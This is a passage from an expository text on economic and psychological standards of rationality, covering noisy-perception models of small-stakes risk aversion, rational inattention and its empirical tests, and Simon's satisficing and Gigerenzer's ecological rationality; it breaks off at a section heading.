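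These experiments show that people have an approximate sense of written numbers and rely on it when they have to be quick. Khaw and colleagues hypothesize that people also rely on it when they have time to do the sums before choosing between bets. The experiments do not show this, and the case for it depends on how well it explains people's choices.

### Early and late noise

Economists had a simpler explanation of why people choose differently when they face the same options twice. They assumed that a person works out the exact value $u_i$ of each option and that a random term then disturbs the comparison, so that she picks the option with the highest

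$$\tilde u_i=u_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

Woodford calls this late noise because it enters after the person has worked out the values. It is convenient for an economist who wants to discover preferences. If the random terms favour neither option, a person will choose the better one more than half the time, and an option she chooses exactly half the time is as good as the alternative. Mosteller and Nogee relied on this when they looked for the prize at which their subject accepted a gamble on half of the trials, and took him to be indifferent at that prize.

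Early noise affects the prize and the stake separately, before the person combines them into a value. She corrects each one towards what is usual, as the lamp buyer does, which may reduce her estimate of a large prize more than her estimate of a small stake. She can therefore refuse a bet more often than not even though accepting it would serve her better. An economist who averaged hundreds of her choices would remove the randomness but not the bias, and would mistake the bias for a preference.

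Khaw and colleagues place the "early" noise in the rough sizes that a person calls to mind when she weighs one sum against another, so it need not arise in the eye. They cite work by Drugowitsch and colleagues, who asked people to average and compare two sequences of images and found that most of the randomness arose while people were combining what they had seen, rather than when they first saw it or reported the answer.

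### Rabin's paradox

Early noise offers a possible explanation for people's caution about small gambles, a long-standing difficulty for expected utility theory. In Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, the subject could stake 5 cents on a gamble with even odds. A prize of 10 cents would have been fair, but the prize had to reach about 10.7 cents before the subject accepted half the time. In expected utility theory, such caution comes from diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra cent matters less than the one before. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences when the stakes are small.

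If the subject wins 10.7 cents, he is 5.7 cents better off after paying his stake. If he loses, he is 5 cents worse off. For him to be indifferent when his wealth is $W$ cents, the gain and the loss must matter equally:

$$u(W+5.7)-u(W)=u(W)-u(W-5).$$

So 5.7 cents on top of his wealth are worth only as much to him as the last 5 cents he already has. Because extra cents are worth less and less, a cent at $W+5.7$ can be worth at most 5/5.7, or about 88%, of a cent at $W-5$. These two points are 10.7 cents apart. If he would be equally cautious at any level of wealth, the value of an extra cent must therefore fall by at least 12% each time he becomes 10.7 cents richer. At that rate even an unlimited fortune, valued at what a cent is worth to him today, would be worth no more than

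$$10.7\times(1+0.877+0.877^2+\dots)=\frac{10.7}{1-0.877}\approx 87\text{ cents}.$$

Losing a dollar would reduce his utility by at least 100 times the value he puts on a cent today. So, to use Woodford's example, he should refuse a coin toss that pays $1 trillion on heads and costs him $1 on tails. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so diminishing marginal utility can't be why he wanted the extra 0.7 cents.

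The usual response, which Rabin and Thaler put forward in 2001, is that people consider each bet separately from the rest of their wealth and dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. Khaw and colleagues find this unsatisfying as a final explanation because it describes what people do but not why anyone would have preferences that work against their own interests. Rabin and Thaler themselves observed that others could take money from such people at very little risk.

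### How noise can look like caution

The alternative that Khaw and colleagues propose begins with a person who has no dislike of small risks at all. She chooses between a certain sum $C$ and a probability $p$ of winning $X$, and she wants as much money as possible on average. This is a reasonable aim for small sums, which hardly change what an extra dollar is worth to her. She knows $p$ exactly, but she has only noisy logarithmic impressions of the two amounts:

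$$r_X\sim N(\log X,\nu^2),\qquad r_C\sim N(\log C,\nu^2).$$

She also has a sense of what sums people usually offer in such settings. The logarithms of these sums follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which is the same for $X$ and $C$. The lamp buyer's calculation, applied to logarithms, then gives her best estimates of the two amounts:

$$E[X\mid r_X]=e^{\alpha+\beta r_X},\qquad E[C\mid r_C]=e^{\alpha+\beta r_C},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2},$$

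where $\alpha$ is the same constant in both. She should take the bet if $p\,E[X\mid r_X]$ is greater than $E[C\mid r_C]$. When we take logarithms of both sides, $\alpha$ cancels and the condition becomes

$$r_X-r_C>\frac1\beta\log\frac1p.$$

The difference between her two impressions averages $\log(X/C)$ and has variance $2\nu^2$, so the probability that she accepts is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log(X/C)-\frac1\beta\log\frac1p}{\sqrt2\,\nu}\right).$$

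She accepts half the time when the top of the fraction is zero, which happens when

$$\frac XC=\left(\frac1p\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In a fair bet, $X/C$ is $1/p$. Since $\beta$ is less than 1, $X/C$ must be higher than that for her to accept the bet half the time. In Mosteller and Nogee's gamble, $p$ is ½, and with $\beta=0.91$ the required ratio is $2^{1/0.91}\approx2.14$. For a stake of 5 cents, the prize must be 10.7 cents.

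This is because her estimates grow more slowly than the sums. When a sum doubles, her typical estimate grows by a factor of only $2^{0.91}$, or 1.88. A prize of 10 cents therefore seems less than twice as large as a stake of 5 cents, and an even chance of winning it doesn't seem worth the stake.

This avoids Rabin's paradox because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two sums. With a stake of $1,000, the same person would want a prize of about $2,140 instead of the fair $2,000. That is slightly cautious, but far from refusing a trillion dollars. Woodford (2025, *Lecture 3*) extends the same reasoning to losses and to imprecise impressions of probability.

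Khaw and colleagues chose $\sigma=0.26$ and $\nu=0.07$ to fit the subject's whole pattern of acceptances. With these values, $\beta$ is about 0.93 and his predicted indifference point is 10.5 cents, slightly below the observed 10.7. The noise level is believable because it is less than half of what people show when they compare fields of dots, and written numerals should be clearer than dots.

The value of $\sigma$, 0.26, is harder to justify. It represents how widely the subject expected the sums to vary, but the logarithms of the prizes in those trials had a standard deviation of 0.34. Khaw and colleagues consider 0.26 close enough. But if we put 0.34 into the formula and keep the noise at 0.07, the indifference point falls to 10.3 cents, and the model explains less than half of the subject's caution. A theorist who can choose what expectations to attribute to people has a lot of room to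 fit their behavior, so data from one man's nickel bets cannot settle whether the model is right.

### An experiment with twenty students

Khaw and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 20 students at Columbia University. On each of several hundred trials, a student chose between a guaranteed sum and a 58% chance of a larger one. The guaranteed sum took six values from $5.55 to $31.40, each about 1.41 times the one before. The prize was between one and four times the guaranteed sum. The experimenters avoided round amounts and probabilities so that students would not treat the task as arithmetic. They also repeated each choice several times in random order to see how consistent the students were.

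If the model is right, multiplying both sums by the same factor should not change how often a student accepts the gamble. A student should accept a 58% chance of $22.20 over a certain $11.10 as often as a 58% chance of $44.40 over a certain $22.20. The results were close to this. When the experimenters plotted how often students accepted against the ratio of the two sums, the curves for the six certain sums nearly coincided, except that the curve for $31.40 was flatter. A single curve for all six sums also described the data better than six separate curves, after a penalty for the extra parameters. This held for 15 of the 20 students individually. Other teams have found similar curves in versions of the experiment.

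They then compared the model with two versions of the late-noise theory. In both, a student has diminishing marginal utility for her winnings in the experiment, which she considers separately from her other wealth, and a random term disturbs her final comparison. The versions differ in the shape of the random term. All three models have two adjustable parameters. The experimenters fitted each model to three quarters of the choices and measured how well it predicted the rest. In the table, a score closer to zero means better predictions:

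| Model | Same parameters for all students | Separate parameters for each student |
|---|---|---|
| Early noise, with logarithmic impressions | −940.0 | −677.5 |
| Late noise, normal random term | −1,001.8 | −763.2 |
| Late noise, logit random term | −993.5 | −688.0 |

The early-noise model predicted best in both columns, but it predicted only slightly better than the next-best model when each student had her own parameters.

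I find the differences between students more persuasive, because the noise model makes a prediction here that its rivals do not.

A student with noisier impressions should choose more randomly and, because her $\beta$ is lower, seem more cautious. In the late-noise theory, separate parameters control randomness and caution, so there is no reason for the two to go together. Among the 19 students whose choices fitted the single-curve pattern reasonably well, those who chose more randomly tended to be more cautious.

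Khaw and colleagues designed the trials so that neither sum would reveal much about the other, and their model assumes that a person expects both sums to come from the same range. But the prize was never smaller than the certain sum, and the middle of its range was twice that sum. A student who had learned this would correct her impression of the ratio of the prize to the certain sum towards 2. With a 58% chance of winning, a bet is fair when that ratio is 1.72, so the correction would tend to make a fair bet look slightly better than it was, and she would seem a little too bold rather than too cautious. The students' caution may have been a good response to the sums they expected when they arrived, but it is harder to call it the best response to the experiment itself.

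The range of stakes was also narrow. Holt and Laury found in 2002 that people became more cautious when real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars. Khaw and colleagues reply that their theory allows for diminishing marginal utility, which may add to people's caution at that level.

Finally, the experiment could not show exactly where the noise was. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, concede that the chance of winning was always 58%, so a bet's average payoff was proportional to its prize. The students might have worked out the average payoff correctly and then remembered it imprecisely. In a new experiment, 28 people stated how much they would pay for bets in which the prize and the probability varied independently. A model with separate noise in the prize and the probability fitted these bids much better than one with noise only in the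 average payoff.

### Rational responses that are still mistakes

Khaw and colleagues write that people "often fail to accurately choose" what would best serve their true objectives, because they act on an imprecise picture of the options. They are therefore not claiming that cautious people choose correctly, and they compare their theory with others that explain behaviour by mistakes instead of unusual preferences.

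A student who takes a certain $22.20 over a 58% chance of $44.40 gives up $3.55 on average. If she dislikes risk enough to accept that loss, as the late-noise theory holds, her choice is correct even by the full-information standard. If Khaw and colleagues are right, she wanted the higher average payoff and failed to choose it. Under their theory, more choices therefore count as errors by the full-information standard than under the theory it is meant to replace, although none do by the given-perception standard. Woodford notes that the same question arises for choices that vary at random. Even if changing tastes and errors lead to identical equations, it matters which of them explains the variation when we judge how well a regulation serves consumers.

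The given-perception standard is easy for this student to meet because it treats her rough impressions as all the information she had. But both amounts were on the screen, and she could have multiplied $44.40 by 0.58 to find that the bet had an expected value of $25.75. Whether she should have done so depends on how much time and effort it would have taken her.

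## The view that people also choose rationally what to perceive

A student who judges $44.40 by its rough size, when she could have multiplied it by 0.58, has in effect decided how carefully to look. Woodford's model of noisy perception describes how she should use the impressions she has. The theory of rational inattention also explains how she got them. It holds that people choose what information to take in by weighing its value against the attention it requires. This theory goes with the given-capacity standard.

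### From search costs to attention

Economists began with the time it takes to go from shop to shop. Stigler observed in *The Economics of Information* (1961) that sellers ask different prices even for identical goods. In February 1959, for example, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. A buyer who asks more dealers will usually find a lower price, but each enquiry takes time.

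In Stigler's simplest example, half of the sellers ask $2 and the other half ask $3:

| Sellers asked | Lowest price found, on average | Saving from the last enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | |
| 2 | $2.25 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $2.125 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $2.0625 | 6.25 cents |

The buyer should keep asking sellers their price until another enquiry would cost more than she expects it to save. If each enquiry takes 10 cents' worth of her time and she decides in advance how many sellers to ask, she should ask three. One time in eight, all three will want $3, and she will pay that although half the sellers in town are cheaper. She has then made an error by the full-information standard, but she searched the right amount. If she were buying ten units, each saving would be ten times as large and she should ask six sellers.

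To work this out, she has to know how much prices vary. Stigler accepted that a buyer who is new to a market doesn't know this, and he left the problem to others.

Stigler's buyer learns the exact price as soon as she asks for it, so search costs can't explain the mistakes of our coffee shopper, who has both labels in front of her. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, places the limit inside the person. What she observes can affect her actions only through a channel of finite capacity, like a telegraph line that can carry only so many signals a minute. Even when all the information is available to her, she may have to choose which part of it to take in.

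Sims measured information as engineers do, by how much it reduces uncertainty. If a person thinks that the possible states of the world have probabilities $p_k$, her uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

With logarithms to base 2, an agent's entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions she would need to find out the truth. She needs three questions if there are eight equally likely states and one if there are two. If there are two states and she is already 90% sure of one of them, her entropy is only 0.47, because she has less to learn.

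Mutual information is the average amount by which her uncertainty about the options falls when she looks at them. If $x$ is the options' true features and $r$ is her representation of them, as before, it is

$$I(x;r)=H(x)-E[H(x\mid r)].$$

It is zero if her glance tells her nothing, and equal to $H(x)$ if she sees everything exactly. The cost $K(\pi)$ in the given-capacity standard, which until now could be anything, becomes $\lambda$ times this amount, so she maximises

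$$E[u(a(r),x)]-\lambda\,I(x;r),$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of one unit of information.

The shopper has much more freedom to choose what she learns than Stigler's buyer, who could choose only how many sellers to ask. She might find out which pack is cheaper per gram without learning either price, or look closely only when a price seems high. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) treats this freedom as the main difference between the theory and earlier work on costly information.

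They also note that Sims originally set a strict limit on mutual information, whereas most later economists have instead subtracted from the person's payoff an amount that grows with it. The two versions lead to the same kind of behaviour for a single decision but differ when the rewards change. Under the later version, a person takes in more information when more is at stake, while a person with a fixed limit can only move her attention from one thing to another.

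### How often she should be right

Suppose that there are two equally likely states and that a person earns $v$ for naming the true one and nothing otherwise. If she is right with probability $q$, her expected reward minus the cost of her information is

$$vq-\lambda\big[\log 2+q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q)\big].$$

(From here on the logarithms are natural ones, which changes only the unit of information.) A small increase in $q$ earns her $v$ per unit of accuracy and costs her $\lambda\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. She does best where the two are equal, which gives

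$$q=\frac{e^{v/\lambda}}{e^{v/\lambda}+1}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, she should be right about 88% of the time when $v=1$ and 98% of the time when $v=2$. The table compares these with guessing and with certainty:

| Accuracy | Cost of information | Net result when $v=1$ | Net result when $v=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 88% | 0.16 | **0.72** | 1.60 |
| 98% | 0.30 | 0.68 | **1.66** |
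| 100% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.65 |

When the reward is 1, she gives the wrong answer 12% of the time, and trying to make fewer mistakes would leave her worse off. Doubling the reward makes most of those mistakes worth avoiding. She never aims for complete certainty, because the effort needed for each further gain in accuracy rises without limit as she approaches 100%.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), solved the problem for any number of options and any beliefs. If option $i$ is really worth $v_i$, the probability that she chooses it is

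$$\frac{P_i\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j\,e^{v_j/\lambda}},$$

where $P_i$ is how often she chooses option $i$ overall. The $P_i$ reflect what she knew before she looked, so she favours options that usually turn out well. When all the options seem alike beforehand, the $P_i$ are equal and cancel out.

This leaves the logit formula, which one of the late-noise models in Khaw and colleagues' experiment also assumes. Matějka and McKay get the same probabilities from someone who makes no slips and has only decided how much to find out. We therefore can't tell from choices that fit the logit formula whether people are making slips or deciding how much to find out.

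The theories differ about duplicate options. Suppose that a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company adds a blue bus that she knows to be just as fast. Under the standard logit formula, she would now take each of the three a third of the time, so the train would lose passengers even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. A rationally inattentive traveller has no reason to learn about the two buses separately, so she still takes the train half the time.

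### Details that are not worth noticing

The theory allows people to ignore details that matter, as well as irrelevant ones such as the colour of a bus when they care only about its speed. In the example with two states, a reward of 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, the person stops learning when she is 88% sure. If she knows from experience that one of the answers is right 90% of the time, she is already surer than that, so she gives that answer without looking. Finding out the truth for certain would raise her expected reward by 0.10, but the theory subtracts 0.16 for the attention this takes, and a partial look would not be worth the attention either.

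A shopper in this position knows that large packs are the better value nine times out of ten, so she buys one without reading the label. When the large pack is not the better value, she overpays. This is an error by the full-information standard but not by the given-capacity standard, because reading the label was not worth the effort. If the reward were 2 instead of 1, she should be 98% sure before choosing, and ignoring the label would be an error by the given-capacity standard too.

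Inattention that is best for the person choosing may be bad for someone else. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. If he expects little of her group, he may reject her without reading her application and never find out that she was an exception. The theory doesn't require his expectations to be accurate, and Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that false expectations do extra damage by leading people to look for information in the wrong places.

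The theory explains people's difficulty in comparing two prices by supposing that they have solved a much harder problem, which is how closely to compare them. This may seem odd, and solving that problem consciously would itself take effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that people behave *as if* they had solved it, and only in decisions they make often. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of applications learns which lines to look at. A driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin is unlikely to pick out the most useful information in time. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the theory weakest for rare decisions, some of which, like buying a house, are among the most important people make.

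The use of entropy is easier to fault. One yes-or-no question is enough to find out whether a display of 100 balls contains 49 or 51 red ones. The same is true of finding out whether it contains 10 or 90. Measured by entropy, the two tasks should therefore be equally hard, but the first is clearly far harder. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that entropy is a poor measure for tasks like these. They think it fits better when people can ask exactly the question they want of someone who knows the answer.

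### What would refute the theory

Entropy is essential to Matějka and McKay's formula but not to the general idea of weighing information against its cost. But if economists can choose any cost they like, it is fair to ask whether any behaviour could prove them wrong.

Caplin and Martin supplied part of the answer with the test described earlier, in which subjects would have gained nothing by consistently switching from one option to another. Let $P(a,x)$ be the share of all occasions on which the options' true features are $x$ and the person chooses $a$. For every option $a$ that she sometimes chooses, and every alternative $b$, the condition is

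$$\sum_x P(a,x)\,u(a,x)\;\ge\;\sum_x P(a,x)\,u(b,x).$$

The left side is what she gets when she chooses $a$, and the right side is what she would have got by choosing $b$ on all those occasions instead.

Here are two people who each choose 100 times between a left and a right box, one of which contains a prize:

| | Prize in left box | Prize in right box |
|---|---|---|
| Anna chooses left | 40 | 10 |
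| Anna chooses right | 10 | 40 |
| Ben chooses left | 40 | 10 |
| Ben chooses right | 40 | 10 |

Anna passes even though she picks the wrong box 20 times, because the times she chose the left-hand box won her 40 prizes, and the right-hand box would have won her only 10. Ben fails because he won 10 prizes on the 50 occasions when he chose the right-hand box, and the left-hand box would have won him 40. Unusual tastes can't explain this, since someone who wanted to avoid the prize should always have chosen the right-hand box. Ben's choices make sense only if he doesn't care whether he wins.

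Caplin and Martin proved that choices meet the condition exactly when they are the best response to some perception. To see why, suppose that whenever Anna chooses the left box, she has the impression that there is an 80% chance the prize is there. That impression is accurate, since the prize is there 40 times out of 50, and it makes the left box the better choice. The same reasoning works for anyone whose choices meet the condition. It doesn't work for Ben, because the only accurate impression he could have when he chooses the right box would make the left box the better choice.

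The condition rules out some mistakes people are known to make. Someone who calls the cab Blue whenever the witness does is right in 12 cases out of 29. If she answered Green in all 29, she would be right in 17. If people kept neglecting the base rate in this way in a setting they knew well, that would refute the theory.

Someone can pass this test and still pay attention to the wrong things. Caplin and Dean therefore added a condition that compares different decisions. Let $G_{ij}$ be the most that a person could expect to earn in decision $i$ by using the information that she gathered for decision $j$, and let $K_j$ be what that information cost her. If she chose her information well in both decisions, then

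$$G_{11}-K_1\ge G_{12}-K_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{22}-K_2\ge G_{21}-K_1.$$

When we add the two inequalities, the costs cancel:

$$G_{11}+G_{22}\ge G_{12}+G_{21}.$$

So she should not be able to gain by swapping her attention between the two decisions. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when a correct answer earns her €1 and 60% of the time when it earns her €10. She expects €6.90 from one question of each kind. If she swapped her attention, she would expect €9.60 for the same total cost, so no cost of attention could make her behaviour rational. With more than two decisions, a similar condition rules out gains from any rotation of attention among them. In their own experiments, Caplin and Dean found that in simple cases subjects adjusted their attention to the rewards as the theory requires.

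### Does attention grow with the reward?

We still can't tell from these two conditions whether people have a fixed capacity, as Sims first assumed, or can improve their perception when it is worth the effort. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes between the two.

If a person has a fixed set of ways to look at things and none costs more than another, then any way of looking that she used for one decision was also available for the others. In the notation above, this requires

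$$G_{ii}\ge G_{ij}$$

for every pair of decisions $i$ and $j$. The condition is stricter than the other two and implies both of them. When two decisions differ only in the reward for a correct answer, it means that people should be equally accurate in both. Someone who does better for a larger reward could have done better for the smaller one too.

Caplin and colleagues applied the test to data from three existing studies. In each, a correct answer earned a chance of a cash prize, and the experimenters varied that chance.

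Dean and Neligh showed 52 people displays of 100 balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. In a second task, 55 people said whether three or four of seven equations were correct. Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov showed people 24 polygons and asked whether more of them had seven sides or nine, with eight- and ten-sided shapes as distractions. Dewan and Neligh asked 81 people to count dots, which numbered from 38 to 42, and to judge whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees.

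The accuracy figures below follow from the reported payoffs. For the dots and angles, they compare the lowest quarter of rewards with the highest:

| Task | Accuracy at low rewards | Accuracy at high rewards | Fixed capacity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red balls | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Equations | 83% | 84% | No |
| Polygons | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| Counting dots | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Angles | 45% | 44% | No |

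In the three tasks where the test rejected fixed capacity, chance would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. Each person faced both low and high rewards, so the differences can't be due to more able people getting the higher ones. With the equations, people were already so accurate at the lowest reward that they had little room to improve.

The polygon results are less clear than the others. Accuracy fell from 69% to 68% when the chance of winning rose from 16% to 32%. Strictly speaking, this also violates Caplin and Dean's condition, but such a small drop could easily be random variation.

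The contrast between dots and angles is the most informative result, because the same people did both tasks. Caplin and colleagues describe judging angles as harder, but people were about equally accurate at the two tasks when the rewards were low. A more likely reason for the difference is that people can recount the dots to be surer of the number, whereas looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much. Caplin and colleagues also mention the possibility that people could have judged the angles better but did not find the extra effort worthwhile even at the highest rewards.

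The results support the general idea that people pay more attention when it earns them more, but they count against the entropy formula, at least in perceptual tasks. In the red-ball task, people at the lowest reward were right about twice as often as they were wrong. Under the formula, multiplying the reward by eight should raise these odds to the eighth power, from 2:1 to about 256:1, so people should have been right more than 99% of the time. They were right 71% of the time. The formula could fit this average only if some people were almost always right and the rest were mostly guessing.

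The results also raise a doubt about the noise model of small-stakes caution, which Caplin and colleagues class among the fixed-capacity theories. If people can sharpen their perception by trying harder, then the noise is partly their own choice, and a standard that takes it as given ignores that choice. However, choosing between bets may be more like judging angles than counting dots. Khaw and colleagues' students did not choose more consistently as the sums rose from $5.55 to $31.40, and if anything they were less consistent at the top. But the largest sum was only about six times the smallest, while the rewards for the red balls differed 19-fold.

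None of these tests can show that people are attentive *enough*. In the red-ball task, trying as hard for the smallest reward as for the largest would have raised a person's chance of winning the $40 by 0.43 percentage points. That is worth 17 cents, and only if the experimenters picked that question for payment. A person could plausibly prefer to give up 17 cents rather than make the extra effort. When someone neglects a decision worth thousands of euros, an economist can still call this rational by assuming that her cost of attention is very high, as long as she is no more careful about smaller decisions. To show that her neglect was an error, the economist would need to measure that cost without relying on the choices in dispute.

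## The view that the ideal agent is the wrong standard

An economist who wants to say how much attention a person should have given a decision has to know how much time and effort that attention would have taken. Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that even the person deciding usually knows neither how much time and effort further search would take nor what it would turn up, and so can't weigh one against the other. Instead, he suggested, people look for an option that is good enough.

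### Selling a house

Simon's example is a man selling a house who would be satisfied with $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He accepts the first offer that reaches his minimum, which Simon called his aspiration level, a term from psychology. Simon soon named this way of choosing "satisficing".

An obvious objection is that anyone would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon answered that the seller may never have both offers in front of him. If the seller turns down $16,000, he has to wait for offers he knows little about.

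He would need to know a lot about them to set the best minimum. Say that he gets one offer a day for four days and must sell by the fourth, and that each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. Simon showed in an appendix that the best minimum for each day is the price the seller can expect if he refuses that day's offer and chooses well afterwards. If $y_{i+1}$ is the next day's offer, the best minimum on day $i$ is

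$$d_i=E[\max(y_{i+1},\,d_{i+1})].$$

The seller has to work backwards. On the fourth day he will take anything and can expect $15,000, so on the third day he should refuse anything lower. Half of the third day's offers are higher, and these average $17,000. On the second day he can therefore expect ½ × 17,000 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,000 by waiting. By the same reasoning, he can expect $16,500 by waiting on the first day. With these minimums he can expect to sell for $16,875.

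A second seller, who calculates nothing, holds out for $20,000 on the first day, lowers his minimum by $2,000 a day and takes whatever he can get on the fourth. He can expect $16,500, about 2% less than the first seller. Simon thought that people behave roughly like this, starting high and adjusting as they watch the offers, and that they find the result good enough. To earn the extra $375, the first seller needs what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the odds of future offers.

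But the second seller does well only because his starting point suits the market. If offers on his street ran from $22,000 to $28,000, he would sell on the first day, for $25,000 on average, while a seller who knew the odds could expect $26,875. Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't. That helps someone who makes the same kind of decision many times, but a man with only one house to sell may not learn that he asked for too little until he has sold it.

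### Why Simon did not just add the cost of thinking

Many economists have read Simon as saying that people optimise once we count the cost of search and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kenneth Arrow making this point, and the theories of Stigler and Sims model people this way. Simon had considered the idea in 1955, writing that if a seller could measure both the price and the cost of finding buyers in money, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But his "central argument" was that people generally can't do this.

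People may also lack a common scale for the things they want. Someone who compares two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may not know how much salary would make up for a bad climate. An ideal agent has to know, because the ordering axiom requires her to rank any two options. A satisficer can set a minimum for each feature and take the first job that meets them all.

People also do not always choose from the options they are given. Simon described to students and friends a decision in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose, and tried to invent safer options outside the problem. The axioms can be used to rank the options on a list, but not to decide when to look for others.

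Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) separates two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is the right behaviour for the person's goals in her circumstances. For example, given the prices and nutrient contents of foods, the problem of finding the cheapest diet with enough of each nutrient has one right answer, whoever is looking for it. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so to judge it we have to look at how the person reached her answer.

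The distinction matters most when nobody can find the right answer in a reasonable time. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities and return home can choose among about 61 quadrillion routes. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. He estimated that eight moves by each side in chess allow about $10^{24}$ continuations. He could analyse two actual positions with fewer than 100 lines of play each by looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one.

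Simon thought that the salesman's best route was out of reach for any problem of substantial size, but by 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest tour through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. They did it by inventing better procedures, which supports Simon's view of what deserves study. It also means that whether anyone could have found the best answer depends on the procedures known at the time.

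All three standards introduced at the start are substantive in Simon's sense, because each requires the best choice under some set of limits. Simon would ask only whether the person deliberated sensibly. His standard is more humane, but "appropriate deliberation" is vague, and he gave no general test for it.

### Rules that suit their surroundings

Gigerenzer has proposed a different standard, ecological rationality, by which a rule of thumb is rational to the degree that it suits the environment in which a person uses it. He illustrates this with an illusion in *Mind, rationality, and cognition* by Chater, Felin and colleagues (2017), a debate among psychologists, economists and biologists. If a disc on a page is dark at the top and light at the bottom, people see a hollow. When they turn the page upside down, they see a bump. The image on the retina is flat, so the brain has to infer depth,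 and it does so by assuming that light comes from above. This assumption works in a world lit by the sun, but it makes people see depth in a disc that is flat.

Woodford could explain this the same way, with the usual direction of light in place of the usual price of a lamp. Gigerenzer disagrees with him about cases where nobody knows the odds. Writing with Samuel Nordli and Peter Todd in the same debate, he distinguishes calculable risk, as in a lottery, from uncertainty, where the best strategy can be worked out only in hindsight. Under uncertainty, the useful question is which rules work in which situations. One of their examples is an ant that judges the size of a possible nest without measuring the floor. It lays a scent trail of fixed length inside, then makes a second pass of fixed length and registers how often it crosses the first. Frequent crossings indicate a small nest.

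A rule can also be badly suited to its environment. Simon described an experiment in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% Xs and 30% Os. Always predicting X is right 70% of the time. Almost everyone looked for patterns instead and guessed X about 70% of the time, which is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists. Looking for patterns is usually a good habit, but this sequence had none.

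### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule called take-the-best in 1996. It is for choosing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The person looks at one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that favours one city. A cue's reliability, or validity, is

$$v=\frac{R}{R+W},$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the larger city and $W$ the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs in which both cities have the feature, or neither does, don't count.

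Say that someone has learned the order in the table and wants to know whether Dortmund or Potsdam is larger:

| Cue | Dortmund | Potsdam | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | No | No | Goes on |
| Top-division football team | Yes | No | Stops and picks Dortmund |
| State capital | No | Yes | Never looks |
| University | Yes | Yes | Never looks |

She is right, since Dortmund has about three times as many people. But the rule would also make her wrongly pick Leverkusen over Bonn, because Leverkusen has the football team.

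Ignoring the later cues does not reduce accuracy if each cue outweighs all those below it combined. If the four features were worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, adding up every point would always lead to the same choice as take-the-best, but with more work. If they were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the lower cues together could outweigh the first, and ignoring them would seem to reduce accuracy. Gigerenzer claims, more surprisingly, that ignoring them can improve accuracy even then.

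### Why ignoring information can help

The reason is that people have to learn from limited experience how much each cue is worth, and they can learn it wrongly. A forecast $\hat y$ that someone bases on a sample of past cases has an average squared error of

$$(E[\hat y]-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)+\sigma^2,$$

where $m$ is the true average of whatever she is forecasting and $\sigma^2$ is variation that nobody could predict. The first two terms are the squared bias and the variance, as in the lamp example, except that the variance now comes from which past cases she happened to see.

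A café owner wants to forecast her sandwich sales. The true averages are 50 on Mondays and 54 on Tuesdays, with a standard deviation of 10 on each day. She could forecast each day from its own records or pool the records for both days. With five weeks of records, the average of five Mondays has a variance of 100/5 = 20 and no bias. The average of all ten days has a variance of only 100/10 = 10, but it centres on 52, so it has a bias of 2 for either day, which adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error. Pooling therefore gives the smaller expected squared error, 14 against 20.

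The table leaves out the unpredictable part, which adds 100 to every figure:

| Weeks of records | Each day separately | Ignoring the day | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 6 | 3.3 |

So it pays to ignore the day while records are scarce, and stops paying after about three months.

The third method, in the last column, is best in every row. The owner starts from the overall average and moves part of the way towards the day's own average, 29% of the way after five weeks and 67% after 25. This is the same as the lamp buyer's correction, which uses all the information and weights each part correctly. But to find the right weight, the owner has to know roughly how much sales usually differ between days. Gigerenzer can object that she often won't know this, to which a Bayesian can reply that she probably has some idea.

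The formula is exact only for squared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance combine differently when an answer is either right or wrong, as in the example of the two cities. The café example therefore only roughly explains why take-the-best succeeds.

### The contests

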